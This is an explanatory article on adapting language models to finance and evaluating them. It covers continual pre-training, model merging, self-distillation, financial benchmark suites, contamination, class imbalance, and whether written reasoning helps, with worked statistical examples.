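Continual pre-training can do less damage than it did to Llama3-8B-Instruct. Xie and colleagues at Amazon used Pythia, which had no instruction-following training to lose. They also chose low learning rates, which keep each update small. The 6.9-billion-parameter version improved on three of four financial tasks and got worse on the fourth, FiQA. Its F1 score on the PhraseBank rose from 0.56 to 0.64.

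Only the version with 1 billion parameters was tested for general ability. After training on all the financial text, its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. The drop was roughly half as large when the model was trained on only a tenth of the text. Its MMLU score hardly changed, but it had started at 26%, about what random guessing would get, so it had almost no room to fall.

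Another approach is to repair the model afterwards. In model merging, a developer combines the parameters of the trained model with those of the model it started from:

merged parameters = w × trained parameters + (1 − w) × original parameters

With w = 0.5, each merged parameter is the average of the two original values. Merging requires no further training and does not make the model slower to run.

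Kapusuzoglu and colleagues at Capital One used a more selective version, which pulls some parts of the network back towards the original more than others. With their strongest setting, the model kept an average of 91% of its original scores, up from 70%. On IFEval it kept 92%, up from 53%, but hard maths recovered only to 67%. The gain on factual questions shrank from 64.9 to 51.9 points, so 80% of it remained, although the abstract gives the figure as 94%.

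Ueda, Portet and colleagues merged Llama-3-8B with a version that another team had trained on financial text (*Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, 2025). The merged model beat the average of the two original models over 18 tasks. Merging the financial version with one trained on mathematics worked better still, but adding a third, trained on Japanese, lowered the overall score. Ueda and colleagues say that merging recovers general knowledge, but the evidence for this is indirect because all 18 tasks are financial. They also chose the merging weights by benchmark score, which tends to inflate the results.

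Merging may also work well with heavy continual pre-training. In *Thomson* (2026), a merged model that had gone through such pre-training beat one that had not, both in its target domain and on general tests, after the same amount of later training.

Self-distillation is meant to prevent the loss. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model only to give a high probability to the next token in the training example. Self-distillation also trains it to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to all possible next tokens, so the model can learn the new material but is penalised for drifting from its earlier behaviour.

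*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces false statements after fine-tuning. Its experiments suggest that learning new facts mainly makes a model forget similar facts it already knew, and that the model forgets more when the facts overlap more. If so, training on financial text may harm a model's existing financial knowledge more than its other knowledge.

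Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, found such a loss. They fine-tuned recent general models on financial questions with written reasoning, then tested them on 778 questions about investment exams, trading and company accounts. In the self-distilled versions, 80% of the training loss came from matching the teacher and 20% from the training examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

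| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.2 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 77.5 | 73.5 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 84.2 | not reported | 85.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on financial material made both models worse at finance. Hayrapetyan and colleagues merged a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with the original by averaging the two, which raised its score from 73.1 to 76.1.

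Hayrapetyan and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and some of these differences are small. The merged model beat the original by seven questions, which could easily be chance. The gap between ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation is more convincing, at about 45 questions for each of the two models. All 778 questions are financial, and the score counts only correct answers. The researchers did not test whether their models still followed instructions as well as before, or whether they would add a cash-flow figure when summarizing a passage that had none.

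## Test suites that cover several abilities

Developers must test an ability to notice that training has damaged it. A broad suite makes this routine by running every model on many kinds of test. *FinBen*, by Xie, Han and colleagues (2024), collected 36 datasets for 24 tasks, from entity recognition to simulated share trading, and tested 15 models on them. *Finance Language Model Evaluation (FLaME)*, by Matlin, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), tested 23 models on 20 datasets. Both teams started from existing financial datasets and sorted them by type of task, whereas Ke and colleagues started from a list of abilities and looked for tests of each one.

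### How the FinDaP suite works

Ke and colleagues surveyed earlier work and consulted two people from the industry, a banking adviser and a financial product manager. They settled on four abilities: knowing the concepts of the field, performing its usual tasks, reasoning, and following instructions. Most of their 35 tests are existing public datasets. This is the FinDaP suite, which takes its name from their training project. (Their own name for it, FinEval, also belongs to an unrelated Chinese benchmark.)

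| Ability | Number of tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 4 | General knowledge, the financial questions in MMLU |
| Tasks | 22 | Sentiment, entity recognition, credit scoring, questions about company reports |
| Reasoning | 8 | Maths problems, common sense, investment exams |
| Instruction following | 1 | MT-Bench |

Only MT-Bench tests instruction following, and six of the eight reasoning tests are unrelated to finance. An average over all 35 tests would mostly reflect the 22 financial tasks, so it makes more sense to read the scores one ability at a time.

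Five of the tests are similar to the training tasks and 30 are novel. Some of the five are very close to the training data. For example, the entity-recognition test has 98 items from the 2015 loan agreements, and the training data include 511 examples from the same dataset.

The model answers directly in nine tests, including all five similar tasks, and writes a chain of thought first in 25 others. MT-Bench is the exception. Each of the other tests uses only one setting, so the suite can't show how much the written reasoning helps on any particular test. Ke and colleagues can read the reasoning to see why an answer is wrong, but the score depends on the final answer.

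### Llama-Fin, its base model and GPT-4o

Llama-Fin is the final model that Ke and colleagues trained from Llama3-8B-Instruct, using joint training and preference alignment. The table compares it with that base model and with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification for investment professionals has three levels of exam, and Ke and colleagues built the hard set from the third.

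| Test | Items | Base model | Llama-Fin | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhraseBank sentiment | 970 | 73.1 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| FiQA sentiment | 235 | 77.9 | 95.3 | 68.5 |
| Entities in loan agreements | 98 | 45.0 | 76.7 | 43.0 |
| Financial questions in MMLU | 1,460 | 65.7 | 64.2 | 86.5 |
| Easier CFA questions | 1,030 | 60.6 | 66.3 | 83.1 |
| Hard CFA questions | 90 | 34.4 | 55.6 | 74.4 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 80 | 7.89 | 7.36 | 9.10 |

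GPT-4o dates from 2024 and OpenAI has replaced it several times since, so the table is too old to use for choosing a model in late 2026. It still shows how much a ranking can depend on the test. Llama-Fin, with 8 billion parameters, beats GPT-4o by 9 points on one sentiment test and 27 on the other, but trails it by 19 points on the hard exam.

Llama-Fin's three wins are all on similar tasks, which it had been trained for and GPT-4o had not. The entity result is the least informative, because a model given only a short prompt is unlikely to label lenders and borrowers as people, as this dataset does. Ke and colleagues also scored this test with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with the correct answer. On the usual metric, entity-level F1, Llama-Fin scores 0.77. FinBen cites an earlier paper in which the older GPT-4 scored 0.83 on the same dataset with solved examples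 in the prompt. A few examples might therefore have removed most of GPT-4o's deficit.

Llama-Fin scored higher than its base model on most of the novel financial tasks. Ke and colleagues count 13 improvements out of 17, but their table shows 12. Some of the gains are tiny, such as 1.3 points on FinanceBench, which amounts to two of its 150 questions about company filings. Llama-Fin also did much worse on some tasks, falling from 66.9% to 44.6% on an Australian credit-scoring dataset with 139 applicants, for example.

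"Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs" describes its model, Llama-Fin, as preserving instruction following, although the model lost half a point on MT-Bench, the only test of this ability in its evaluation suite. A buyer might accept that loss in exchange for better exam results.

Ke and colleagues also tested Palmyra-Fin, a specialised 70-billion-parameter model from the company Writer. It scored 67.1% on the PhraseBank and 25.6% on the hard CFA questions, both lower than the 8-billion-parameter base model's scores. CFA multiple-choice questions normally have three options, so random guessing should score about 33%. Writer reports strong CFA results for Palmyra-Fin, so a problem with the prompt or the extraction of answers seems a more likely explanation than weak financial knowledge.

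### Eighteen sentences and eighteen exam questions

The paper's most useful comparison is between two checkpoints of the same model, before and after preference alignment.

| Version | PhraseBank | Hard CFA questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 73.1 | 34.4 |
| After joint training | 93.0 | 35.6 |
| After preference alignment | 91.1 | 55.6 |

Joint training produced all of the model's gain on the PhraseBank sentiment test but almost none of its gain on the exam, where the model still did little better than guessing after this stage. Preference alignment then produced nearly all of the exam gain. A developer who looked only at sentiment scores would have released the jointly trained model without preference alignment.

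The PhraseBank percentages correspond to 902 and 884 correct answers out of 970, and the exam percentages to 32 and 50 out of 90. Both scores changed by 18 answers, which is a fifth of the exam but less than 2% of the PhraseBank.

The test questions are a sample of all the questions that the examiners could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. This is sampling error. For two scores p₁ and p₂, each on n questions, the usual estimate for the difference is:

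standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference. For the exam:

1.96 × √[(0.556 × 0.444)/90 + (0.356 × 0.644)/90] ≈ 0.14

The gain is therefore 20 points, plus or minus 14, and is unlikely to be zero. On the PhraseBank, the same calculation gives a loss of 1.9 points, plus or minus 2.4, so preference alignment may not have harmed sentiment labelling at all.

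This formula assumes the two checkpoints answered different questions, but they answered the same ones. The exact interval depends on how many answers changed in each direction, and Ke and colleagues report only totals. This matters little for the exam, because even if the two checkpoints had no correct answers in common, the margin would be about 19 points, just under the observed gain. It matters more for the PhraseBank. If preference alignment made 18 correct answers wrong and corrected none, the margin would be only 0.8 points and the loss would be real. If the checkpoints differed in correctness on more than about 84 sentences, chance could explain the loss.

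All eight reasoning scores rose after preference alignment, which suggests that reasoning did improve. But on the easier CFA test, which has eleven times as many questions as the hard set, the score rose only 4 points, from 62.3% to 66.3%. The 20-point gain on the hard set therefore probably overstates the effect of the training. The interval also doesn't account for variation between training runs, since a second run with the same data would produce a slightly different model.

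Sampling error is a much bigger problem in FinBen's trading test, which covers only ten stocks. GPT-4 made an average return of 28%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 25 points. Buying and holding the shares lost 4%, plus or minus 22 points. GPT-4o, the newer model, lost almost 6%. The intervals are too wide to establish that GPT-4 trades better than GPT-4o.

### Exam practice in the training data

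Ke and colleagues made the preference data from CFA preparation material, so the model's CFA result may come from familiarity with the exam, without much improvement in financial reasoning. In the worst case, the training data contained some of the test questions, a problem called contamination, and the model reproduced the answers from it.

Ke and colleagues checked for contamination by searching the training data for 10-grams, or runs of ten words, that also occurred in the test items. They flagged a training example if it shared such a run and more than half of its characters matched a test item. They found a contamination rate of 0.003%, with no complete matches. When they read the flagged examples, they found that these shared instructions or passages with test items but had different questions and answers.

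The reported 0.003% is less reassuring than it looks because it is a share of millions of training examples. If the check covered only the 3.16 million instruction-tuning prompts, 0.003% would be about 95 examples, and the hard exam has only 90 questions. The relevant figure is the share of test questions with a match in the training data, which could be high even when the reported rate is tiny. The manual check is better evidence, but neither check would reliably catch a reworded question.

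Memorizing particular questions is still unlikely to explain the whole gain. The instruction-tuning data already contained about 2,950 exercises from CFA preparation books, and the checkpoint trained on them scored 35.6%.

Familiarity with the type of question is harder to rule out. Ke and colleagues list both CFA exams as novel tasks, although the training data contain the same type of question. MathQA, a set of maths problems, is another doubtful case because the plain text for continual pre-training included nearly 30,000 problems from the same source. The CFA result therefore shows that practice at exam reasoning makes a model better at it, but an analyst's work resembles the practice material less than the exams do.

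The test scores may also have influenced the training recipe. Ke and colleagues say they did not look at test set results during development, but their appendix describes an earlier version of preference alignment that made little difference to several test tasks, including both CFA exams, and presents the final method as an improvement on it. Developers who choose a method because it does well on a test will tend to overestimate it, even if the training data contains no test questions.

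### A model that never finds a claim

In one of Ke and colleagues' tests, the model has to decide from a customer's details whether there is a travel-insurance claim. Accuracy fell from 98.5% before preference alignment to 41.5% after it.

Claims are rare in this dataset, and a FinBen result gives an idea of how rare. FinGPT had an F1 of 0.98 on the same task but a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of zero. MCC compares a model's yes-or-no answers with the correct ones. It is 1 if all of them match, around 0 if the answers are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if all of them are wrong:

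MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong "yes" and "no" answers. If a model always gives the same answer, the formula divides zero by zero, and evaluators set the result to zero.

The FinGPT checkpoint probably answered "no" almost every time. If a share q of the customers have no claim, a program that always answers "no" has a weighted F1 of 2q²/(1 + q). This equals 0.98 when q is about 98.7%, or between 98.3% and 99.0% allowing for rounding. The two teams list different numbers of test items, so the share in Ke and colleagues' version may differ a little, but their 98.5% falls inside this range.

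Suppose there are 1,000 customers and 15 of them have claims. Three imaginary programs show how little accuracy reveals:

| Program | Claims found | False alarms | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 0 | 98.5% | 0 |
| Flags 600 customers, including all 15 with claims | 15 | 585 | 41.5% | 0.10 |
| Flags 570 customers, all wrongly | 0 | 570 | 41.5% | −0.14 |

A fall from 98.5% to 41.5% could therefore mean that the model got either worse or slightly better at recognising claims. An insurer would have little use for any of the three programs.

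Ke and colleagues suggest that such tasks may be easy and that explicit reasoning makes models do worse on them. They point to two other large falls, from 86.6% to 35.1% on a second insurance dataset and from 96.4% to 40.8% on Taiwanese company bankruptcies. Both datasets are also very unbalanced. In FinBen, models with an MCC of zero had F1 scores of up to 0.96 on the insurance data and 0.95 on the bankruptcies, which implies that about 97% of the cases in each belong to one class.

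For a similar dataset of Polish bankruptcies, Ke and colleagues reported MCC instead of accuracy. MCC rose from 0.007 to 0.153 after preference alignment. The model had apparently begun to recognise a few failing companies. Measured by accuracy, this improvement might also have looked like a sharp decline.

### FinBen and the limits of instruction tuning

FinBen covers a wider range of financial tasks than the FinDaP suite but has no general tests of knowledge or conversation, so it is better for finding gaps in a model's financial skills than for detecting damage to its other abilities.

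FinMA's results on this suite fit the pattern from earlier tests, with a high score on the PhraseBank and a very low one on FinQA. They also show that a specialised model can be good at one kind of label and poor at another. FinMA beat GPT-4 on headline classification, with an F1 of 0.97 against 0.86, but did badly on short labelling tasks that it had not been trained on. It scored 0.14 at telling completed mergers from rumours, while Llama 2 7B, a general model of the same size, scored 0.70.

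Xie and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps with text analysis but does little for harder tasks such as question answering and forecasting. As in FLARE, every model's share-price predictions were close to random guessing. The risk-management results need more caution because several models put every case in the same class.

Some of FinBen's other scores seem to reflect faults in the test more than in the models. All twelve models in the main results table scored zero for word overlap on summaries of earnings calls. Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemini both scored zero on FinQA, although a model that can read a company report should get at least one of the 1,147 questions right.

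### Do the tests understate general models?

Matlin and colleagues argue that weak test methods have led people to underrate general models. On FinQA, they report 76.7% for Llama 3 8B, which scored zero in FinBen, and 82.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used the instruction-tuned version of Llama, and the Gemini models tested in the two suites may also differ, so some of the gap may be real. Much of it probably comes from the scoring. FinBen requires an exact match with the correct answer, which can fail a model that writes "34.81%" where the answer key has "34.8%". In FLaME, one language model extracts the answer and another judges whether it is right.

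The PhraseBank results in FLaME also weaken the case for Llama-Fin. GPT-4o scored 92.9% in FLaME but only 82.2% in Ke and colleagues' test, where Llama-Fin scored 91.1%. Gemma 2 9B, a general Google model about the same size as Llama-Fin, scored 94.0% in FLaME. The teams may have used different PhraseBank sentences, and those the annotators agreed on are easier. But Llama 3 8B scored almost the same in both tests (73.8% and 73.1%), which would be surprising if one set were much easier. Differences in the prompt may explain more of the gap between GPT-4o's scores than differences in the sentences.

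FLaME's judge is a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which may mark some wrong answers as correct. Matlin and colleagues wrote their prompts using tests on Llama 3 8B, so the prompts may suit other models less well. They also warn that general models' original training data may have included FinQA and other public test sets. If so, FLaME scores could overstate how well these models handle a new company report.

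The suite also does not settle whether financial training is worthwhile, because Matlin and colleagues tested no specialised models. They left out the 2015 loan agreements because the labels were poor, and excluded share-price forecasting and trading. To save money, they gave the models no solved examples and did not ask for a chain of thought.

Even with more forgiving scoring, some tasks remained very hard. In one, models had to match the numbers in company filings to thousands of accounting labels, and the best F1 was 0.057. On ConvFinQA, the conversational version of FinQA, four models scored between 71% and 85%, while the other 19 scored 42% or less. The top two, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, both reason at length before they answer, but so does QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored only 28%.

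## Direct answers compared with written-out reasoning

To measure how much written reasoning contributes to a score, an evaluator has to run the same model on the same questions with a direct prompt and again with a chain-of-thought prompt, as in *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning in Financial Document Question Answering* (2024), and then subtract one accuracy from the other. Neither the FinDaP suite nor FLaME can show this contribution.

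### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about company accounts both ways and gets 60 right each time.

| | Right with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right with a direct answer | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong with a direct answer | 15 | 25 |

The model scored 60% both with and without written reasoning, but writing out its reasoning corrected 15 answers and made 15 others wrong. A second model could also score 60% both times by getting the same 60 questions right. A buyer should treat these two models differently. If the first model's gains were all on calculations and its losses all on definitions, using written reasoning only for calculations would raise its score to 75%.

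The gained and lost answers also determine how certain the difference is. For g gained and l lost answers out of n questions:

standard error = √[g + l − (g − l)²/n] / n

If a model on a 100-question test gains 20 correct answers and loses 8 when it writes out its reasoning, its score rises by 12 points, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 10. If it gains 12 and loses none, the score rises by the same amount, but the interval is only plus or minus 6. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so some answers would change even if the evaluator ran the same prompt twice. Running the direct prompt a second time shows how many changes to expect from chance.

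### What a gain or a loss may mean

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so it has little computation available for a multi-step calculation when it answers directly. If it first writes that revenue rose by $12 million, it can use that figure to work out the percentage. A higher score with written-out reasoning therefore suggests that the task needs intermediate steps and that the model can carry them out. The score can also rise because of the format, if the reasoning prompt specifies how to state the final answer and the direct prompt does not.

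A score that doesn't improve with written-out reasoning is harder to interpret than one that does. The model may already be able to answer from memory or surface cues, as with many sentiment labels. Or it may lack a formula it needs, in which case writing out more steps won't help.

Researchers often attribute lower scores with written-out reasoning to overthinking, but they use the word in two ways. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) uses it for reasoning tokens that bring little or no improvement, which waste money but need not lower the score. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) uses it for longer reasoning that makes results worse in maths and science. It found signs of genuine reconsideration in 67.5% of the cases where an answer changed for the worse.

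Written-out reasoning may also score lower because the model runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer, or because the scoring program fails to find the answer in a longer text. Okochi, Sim and Okada at the Nomura Research Institute encountered the second problem in *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026). One of their models scored below its official counterpart largely because it repeated itself or ignored the answer format. Evaluators should count such invalid outputs before attributing a lower score to the reasoning.

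### Sentiment labels

In *Reasoning or Overthinking*, Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), of the asset manager BlackRock, ran this comparison on all 4,845 sentences of the Financial PhraseBank. They tested three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, the last of which is a small model trained to reason before it answers. Each model labelled every sentence with four prompts, which asked for the label alone, short reasoning and then the label, long reasoning and then the label, or the label and then an explanation.

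The table gives F1 scores, with the three labels weighted equally, for sentences on which all annotators agreed and sentences on which only 50–65% agreed.

| Model | Annotators | Direct | Short reasoning | Long reasoning | Label, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Unanimous | 0.895 | 0.841 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| GPT-4o | Divided | 0.561 | 0.548 | 0.505 | 0.560 |
| GPT-4.1 | Unanimous | 0.890 | 0.776 | 0.799 | 0.830 |
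| GPT-4.1 | Divided | 0.552 | 0.504 | 0.534 | 0.537 |
| o3-mini | Unanimous | 0.797 | 0.776 | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| o3-mini | Divided | 0.504 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.542 |

Over the whole dataset, GPT-4o with direct answers agreed most closely with the human labels among the three general models, at 0.776. GPT-4.1 nearly matched it at 0.772. Vamvourellis and Mehta also tested two small encoders. Araci's FinBERT scored 0.883, but it was trained on 3,101 sentences from the same dataset. FinBERT-Tone, which was trained on analysts' reports, scored 0.751.

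GPT-4.1 lost accuracy on neutral sentences when it used short reasoning. It labelled about 510 fewer of them correctly than with direct answers, though it labelled about 70 more positive sentences correctly. With reasoning, it labelled many neutral sentences "positive", and the annotators also found those two labels the hardest to tell apart.

Vamvourellis and Mehta conclude that reasoning makes the models overthink. The results from the fourth prompt don't fit this conclusion well. It asks for the label first, and a model writes from left to right, so the explanation that follows can't have changed the label. GPT-4.1's score on the unanimous sentences still fell from 0.890 to 0.830 with this prompt, about half of its loss with short reasoning. GPT-4o lost as much with this prompt as with long reasoning. A good part of the effect must therefore come from the wording of the prompts.

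They also argue that longer reasoning does more harm, because F1 was lower on sentences for which a model wrote more. With long reasoning, o3-mini scored 0.850 on the 20% of sentences with the shortest outputs and 0.446 on the 20% with the longest. But models probably write more about difficult sentences, which they would often get wrong anyway. Comparing the prompts is fairer, and on the unanimous sentences all three models did slightly better with long reasoning than with short.

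Some of the models' "wrong" labels are defensible. Annotators usually labelled even a 1% rise in sales positive, while models that reasoned at length sometimes labelled it neutral because the growth was so small or came from an acquisition. Other labels were real mistakes. For example, o3-mini labelled a sentence positive because it treated a company's presence in a few American towns as a sign of growth. A direct prompt is better and cheaper for sorting headlines as these annotators would.

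### FinQA and the low score for o1

Written reasoning should help more with the multi-step arithmetic in FinQA. Each question comes with text and a table from a company's financial report, and the model has to find the right figures there before calculating. Experts wrote the questions and answers.

Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested general and reasoning models on 1,100 of these questions in *Fino1*. GPT-4o answered 72.5% correctly, while o1, OpenAI's first large reasoning model, answered 49.1% correctly. TheFinAI's *Fino1 Leaderboard* shows the same scores. The gap of about 260 questions is far too large to be sampling error. Qian and colleagues take results like this as evidence that general reasoning training doesn't transfer well to finance.

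However, the FinQA prompt asked the models to answer the question from the context, and did not tell them whether to show any steps. GPT-4o could write out its calculation, and probably often did, so this was not a comparison between direct answers and reasoning.

The prompt also did not specify an answer format. A second model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, extracted the final number from each response, and a program compared it with the reference. The other two tests had stricter prompts, and o1 did much better on them relative to GPT-4o. DM-Simplong has 100 questions about long documents with several tables, and its prompt required a closing sentence with the answer. o1 scored 56% on this test and GPT-4o scored 60%. XBRL-Math has 90 questions that come with the formula, and its prompt asked for the number alone. o1 scored 74.4% and GPT-4o scored 72.2%.

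Format or extraction is therefore a likely cause of much of the FinQA gap, but confirming this would require o1's actual responses. The published error analysis instead covers questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong and DeepSeek-V3 got right. In one of the two examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked for a sum and gave a detailed breakdown.

The second example raises doubts about the reference answer. The question asked for an average share price in a British employee share plan. The reference answer was 719, the company's expense per share, while DeepSeek-R1 gave 4,078, the price that employees paid. The ratio of the two figures is 15 to 85, as it would be if employees got a 15% discount and the company recorded the discount as its expense. If so, DeepSeek-R1's answer is much closer to a share price than the reference answer is.

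The leaderboard allows a broader check, because it includes several reasoning models alongside general models of the same family.

| General model | Reasoning model | FinQA | XBRL-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1 | 72.5 → 49.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2 → 65.1 | 76.7 → 86.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 68.2 → 66.7 | 70.0 → 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 73.1 → 65.5 | 65.6 → 84.4 |
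| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 54.1 → 46.0 | 62.2 → 81.1 |

All five reasoning models did worse on FinQA and better on XBRL-Math. XBRL-Math comes closer to comparing reasoning with direct answers, because its prompt told the models to give only the result, while the reasoning models could still work through the problem first. On that test, reasoning seems to help a lot with financial arithmetic, although 90 questions is a small sample.

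The Llama and Qwen models' losses on FinQA may have another cause. Qian and colleagues limited the output of models with up to 72 billion parameters to 512 tokens. Reasoning models often need more than that, so some may have been cut off before they reached an answer. The limit did not apply to o1 or DeepSeek-R1. The two best models on ConvFinQA in FLaME were reasoning models, which makes it less likely that such models are generally weak at these questions.

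Qian and colleagues trained Fino1-8B from Llama 3.1 8B on solutions that GPT-4o had written to FinQA's training questions. The leaderboard version scores 73.0% on FinQA, up from 54.1% for its base model, and 84.4% on XBRL-Math, up from 62.2%. Part of the FinQA gain comes from practice on the same kind of question and answer. The XBRL-Math gain is more impressive because the training solutions came from a different dataset, but the Llama 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's general output did almost as well. Training on financial reasoning data doesn't always help. Fin-R1, which was trained on such data, scored 30.0% on XBRL-Math, while the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 42.2%.

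### The Chinese FinEval benchmark

*FinEval* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with chain of thought on a much wider range of questions. The benchmark has 8,351 questions on academic subjects, industry tasks, computer security and the use of software tools. The team tested 19 models on a fifth of them. The academic and security questions are the easiest to compare because they are all multiple choice with four options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no examples.

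| Model | Academic, direct | Academic, reasoning | Security, direct | Security, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.7 | 76.5 | 81.8 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.7 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 50.4 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.7 | 66.2 | 73.1 | 70.4 |
| XuanYuan3-70B (financial) | 55.2 | 57.2 | 74.4 | 66.0 |
| DISC-FinLLM (financial) | 39.1 | 45.0 | 25.2 | 35.0 |

All 14 open models did better on the academic questions with chain of thought, and 11 did worse on security. Qwen2.5-7B gained 7 points on academic questions and lost 21 on security, but its overall score barely changed. It scored 62.3 with direct answers and 62.5 with reasoning, although the first figure also includes the tool-use tasks. Its largest academic gain was in accounting, from 64.5% to 75.9%, while its economics score fell slightly.

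Many security questions test recall, such as which password storage method to avoid. That could explain why reasoning doesn't help, but not why Qwen2.5-7B lost about 63 of 297 answers. Reasoning may have led the model from correct answers to wrong ones, or the scoring program may have failed to find correct answers it gave, and the totals don't show which.

Specialised models could benefit from reasoning too. With five examples in the prompt, XuanYuan3-70B scored 56.8% on academic questions when it answered directly and 65.6% when the examples included reasoning.

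The results for commercial models are much less reliable. GPT-4o has the same score in both settings on all eleven security topics, and its academic scores with chain of thought exactly match its five-example direct scores. This looks like a copying error. Guo and colleagues also include a chain-of-thought example in which the model gives its answer before the steps. If that order was common, much of the written reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

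### Models that reason by default

Most of these models date from a time when models reasoned at length only if prompted to. Many newer ones do so by default, and an instruction to answer directly may not stop them. Vamvourellis and Mehta had this problem with o3-mini, which kept reasoning internally under the direct prompt, so its "direct" scores in their study reflect hidden reasoning.

Some open models have a switch that turns reasoning off. Okochi and colleagues compared the two settings on Japanese financial tests in 2026, with these results:

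| Test | Qwen3-14B, off | Qwen3-14B, on | gpt-oss-20b, off | gpt-oss-20b, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in company reports | 91.7 | 92.0 | 91.1 | 91.8 |
| Securities analyst exam | 87.6 | 93.3 | 81.3 | 90.5 |
| Accountancy exam | 41.8 | 49.4 | 33.5 | 38.5 |
| Financial planning exam | 47.0 | 53.4 | 41.8 | 49.7 |
| Securities sales exam | 64.3 | 67.2 | 58.2 | 64.2 |
| Average | 66.5 | 71.0 | 61.2 | 66.9 |

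Both models improved on every exam, by 3 to 9 points, and hardly changed on sentiment. This is consistent with the view that sentiment labels need few reasoning steps, but it does not show the harm that Vamvourellis and Mehta reported. The sentiment scores were already above 90%, so they also had less room to rise.

Okochi and colleagues then varied the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a fixed number of tokens or adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue. Exam scores rose with reasoning length up to about 1,024 tokens, then levelled off. Beyond 4,096 tokens, the models mostly repeated their conclusions. Cutting the reasoning off lowered scores by several points even when the model had written about as much as it normally would, so a strict token limit can make reasoning look less useful than it is.

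Commercial models are harder to test this way. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that the lowest setting for Google's Gemini 3 Flash preview still involves a little reasoning, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview doesn't offer even that setting. The amount of reasoning behind a label such as "low" also differs between companies, so two companies' models set to "low" may use very different amounts of computation.

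Labels can mislead with open models as well. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 still reasons in the "non-thinking" setting, which only leaves the reasoning out of the token count. Two settings with no reasoning can also give different results. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test with images and video, some models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate when the prompt included an empty reasoning section than when the evaluators switched reasoning off. In the Japanese tests, reasoning raised scores by an average of 4.5 points for one model and 5.8 for the other, so the choice of "off" setting could matter about as much as the reasoning.

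## Grading the steps of a chain of reasoning

Comparing a model's scores with and without written reasoning shows whether the reasoning raises the score. The reasoning itself may still be wrong, because only the final answer is graded.

Suppose a company has a net income of $120 million and owes $20 million in dividends to preferred shareholders, who come before ordinary shareholders. Over the year it had a weighted average of 50 million ordinary shares, which counts a share issued halfway through the year as half a share. Earnings per share are the income left for ordinary shareholders divided by this average:

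(120 − 20) / 50 = 2.00

A model that forgets the dividends and uses the 60 million shares in existence at the end of the year gets the same result:

120 / 60 = 2.00

The model gets full marks for its answer, but an accountant grading the two steps would give it none, since it used the wrong income and then the wrong number of shares. The two mistakes happen to cancel out. If preferred dividends were $30 million, the correct answer would be 1.80, and the model would still answer 2.00.

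### FinChain's templates

To grade steps automatically, an evaluator needs a correct solution to compare them with. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) generates these solutions with templates. (The lead author, Zhuohan Xie, is not the Xie of PIXIU and FinBen.) Each template is a short program that picks random names and numbers, writes a question and works out the answer step by step. In one, someone invests between $1,000 and $7,000 for one to three years with quarterly compounding. The program calculates the final value, then subtracts the original sum to get the interest.

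FinChain covers 58 topics in 12 domains, from corporate finance to cryptocurrency. Each topic has two basic templates, two intermediate ones and one advanced one, which average about two, three and four steps respectively. Xie and colleagues made ten versions of each of the 290 templates, for a total of 2,900 test questions.

A language model helped write the templates, and ten people with financial training checked them. They found and corrected faults in 29 of the 290 templates, including five that used the wrong formula. Only one person checked each template in the main round, so a few faults probably remain.

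### The ChainEval formula

FinChain's scoring method, ChainEval, compares the model's steps with the reference steps. Every possible pair of steps gets a score:

pair score = similarity of wording × match of values

An encoder measures how similar two steps are in wording, with a score close to 1 when they mean nearly the same thing. A separate comparison of their values gives 1 if they differ by no more than 5% and 0 otherwise. A step with the wrong result scores 0 overall, even if it is worded well.

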